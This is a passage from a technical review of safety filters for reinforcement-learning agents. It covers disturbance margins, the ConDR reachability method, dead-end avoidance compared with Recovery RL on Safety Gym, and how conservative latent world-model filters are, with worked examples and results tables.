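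Other filters avoid this calculation. Barrier functions can require little computation if the equations of motion have a suitable form, but limits on force or acceleration make them harder to design. Predictive filters search for a safe backup plan while the agent runs, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes as shifting the computation from the design stage to operation. Learned filters can handle more variables but usually lose the formal guarantee. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its filter with a reward for each safe step and a penalty for large corrections, to minimize interference.

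A filter must also allow for disturbances. Suppose a gust can push the car in the braking example towards the limit with an acceleration of up to 0.2. The car can then rely on a braking rate of only 0.8, and it needs 0.625 units instead of 0.5 to stop from a speed of 1. If gusts never exceed 0.1, then 0.556 units would be enough, and the filter brakes too early. The constraint itself requires the 0.556 units, but the loss of performance from braking any earlier is avoidable. If the disturbance is Gaussian, there may be no action that is certain to be safe, in which case Ω* is empty and the theorem does not apply.

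Model error has a similar effect. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to estimate the reachability values and deliberately lower its estimates by a margin. With a margin of ε and a time horizon of τ, the ideal estimate is at most ετ below the true value, and the method can tolerate model errors up to a size set by ε. For ε = 0.1 and a horizon of 1 second, the filter could stop an agent up to 0.1 units early. With the edge at 0.9, stopping the full 0.1 units early would raise the loss from 0.01 to 0.04.

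The guarantee requires the network to meet its training condition everywhere, which nobody can confirm from a finite number of samples. In tests, though, ConDR ruled out fewer safe states than two earlier methods did. Givens and colleagues matched the methods on how often they mistook unsafe states for safe ones, and ConDR classed the smallest region as unsafe.

### Learning where recovery becomes impossible

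Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already tried to learn the least restrictive boundary in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*. Their filter is designed to block only actions that lead to "dead ends", states from which the agent cannot recover.

The dead-end method changes one part of Recovery RL, the estimate of how dangerous an action is. Recovery RL estimates this danger as if the task policy continued after the action. Early in training the task policy is poor, so many recoverable states look dangerous and the agent rarely explores them. The dead-end method instead assumes that a recovery policy, trained only for safety, takes over, so the agent can explore more of these states.

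The proof assumes that the environment has no randomness and that every dead end leads to failure within H steps. Under the best recovery policy, a recoverable state has an expected discounted cost of 0, while a dead end has a cost of at least γ^(H−1). With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, this minimum is 0.39, so a threshold can separate the two. The gap shrinks as H grows. On tasks like *Tilt*, no such H exists because a fall can take arbitrarily long.

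Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym's Level 1 Goal tasks, ending each episode at the first violation. The table gives the average return and the violation rate over 500 test episodes.

| Robot | SAC without a filter | Recovery RL | Dead-end method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 12.6 at 75% | 1.2 at 8% | 14.1 at 4% |
| Car | 16.7 at 73% | 1.8 at 4% | 15.4 at 9% |
| Doggo | 17.0 at 91% | 7.0 at 22% | 7.0 at 5% |

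For the point robot, the dead-end method was safer than Recovery RL and achieved 12 times the return. Most of Recovery RL's loss on that task therefore came from its filter. The car's return also rose sharply, but its violation rate doubled. Both methods learned about danger from two million recorded steps, half of them from training a SAC agent without a filter, so their low violation counts during training don't include the unsafe experience in that data.

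The Doggo result shows a practical limit of training with a filter in place. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added the dead-end filter to an already trained SAC policy, the policy earned 13.3 with violations in 0.2% of episodes. The policy trained with the filter earned only 7.0. The researchers suggest that the filter made exploration harder and that the agent needed more time. The optimality theorem describes what an agent can eventually learn, not how long it will take.

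### Measuring how cautious a learned filter is

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured how many safe actions a filter rejects when it is allowed to miss only a fixed share of unsafe ones. The agent pushed a ball through a maze past a block visible only in camera images. It planned the ball's movements with a world model, a network that compresses images into a short code and predicts how the code will change.

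One filter took the world model's encoding as input, and another used a separate encoder trained only to predict safety. The world model's encoding had lost the position of the block, so the first filter could not tell when an action was safe with the block in one place but unsafe with it in another. To catch the unsafe actions, it had to refuse many safe ones.

| Unsafe actions the filter may accept | Safe actions refused, world model's code | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
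|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 1% | 40% | 21% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

A separate, better encoder recovered most of the performance lost with the first filter, but with slightly more collisions. At the 2% level, the ball reached 39% of its reachable goals with the first filter and 72% with the separate encoder, the same as with no filter. Collisions ended 48% of episodes without a filter, 7% with the separate encoder and 4% with the first filter.

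The refusal rate alone is a poor measure of lost performance. A third filter, which knew the block's exact position, refused 26% of safe actions, nearly as many as the filter on the world model's code, yet the ball reached 74% of its goals. Mootz and colleagues measured refusals on random actions, many of which a planner may never choose. *V-OCBF* measures caution by the volume of states from which the agent can start safely, and this measure has the same weakness. In the one-dimensional example, a filter that stops at 1.9 instead of 2 removes as much space as one that stops at 0.8 instead of 0.9, but only the filter that stops at 0.8 reduces the reward.

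### Comparing a filter with a cost budget

A perfect filter solves a CMDP with a budget of zero, while most benchmark methods have a budget of 25. The best achievable return differs between these two problems, so a filtered agent can earn a lower return even if it has learned just as well.

On the easiest CRAX circle task, the estimated best return is 112 at zero cost and 120 at a cost of 25. CRPO earned 114.5 within the budget of 25, about 6 points below the estimated best for that budget. A perfectly trained agent behind a perfect filter would earn 112 and rank below CRPO, even though it would have reached the estimated best return at zero cost. The filter also applies throughout training, while the budget usually has to hold only for the final policy.

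A fairer comparison would measure each method against the best return possible under its own safety requirement. Setting every method's budget to zero is not entirely fair, because the theory behind Lagrangian methods does not cover a zero budget. The alternative is to let the filter use a nonzero budget too, as SOOPER does before its cautious policy takes over.
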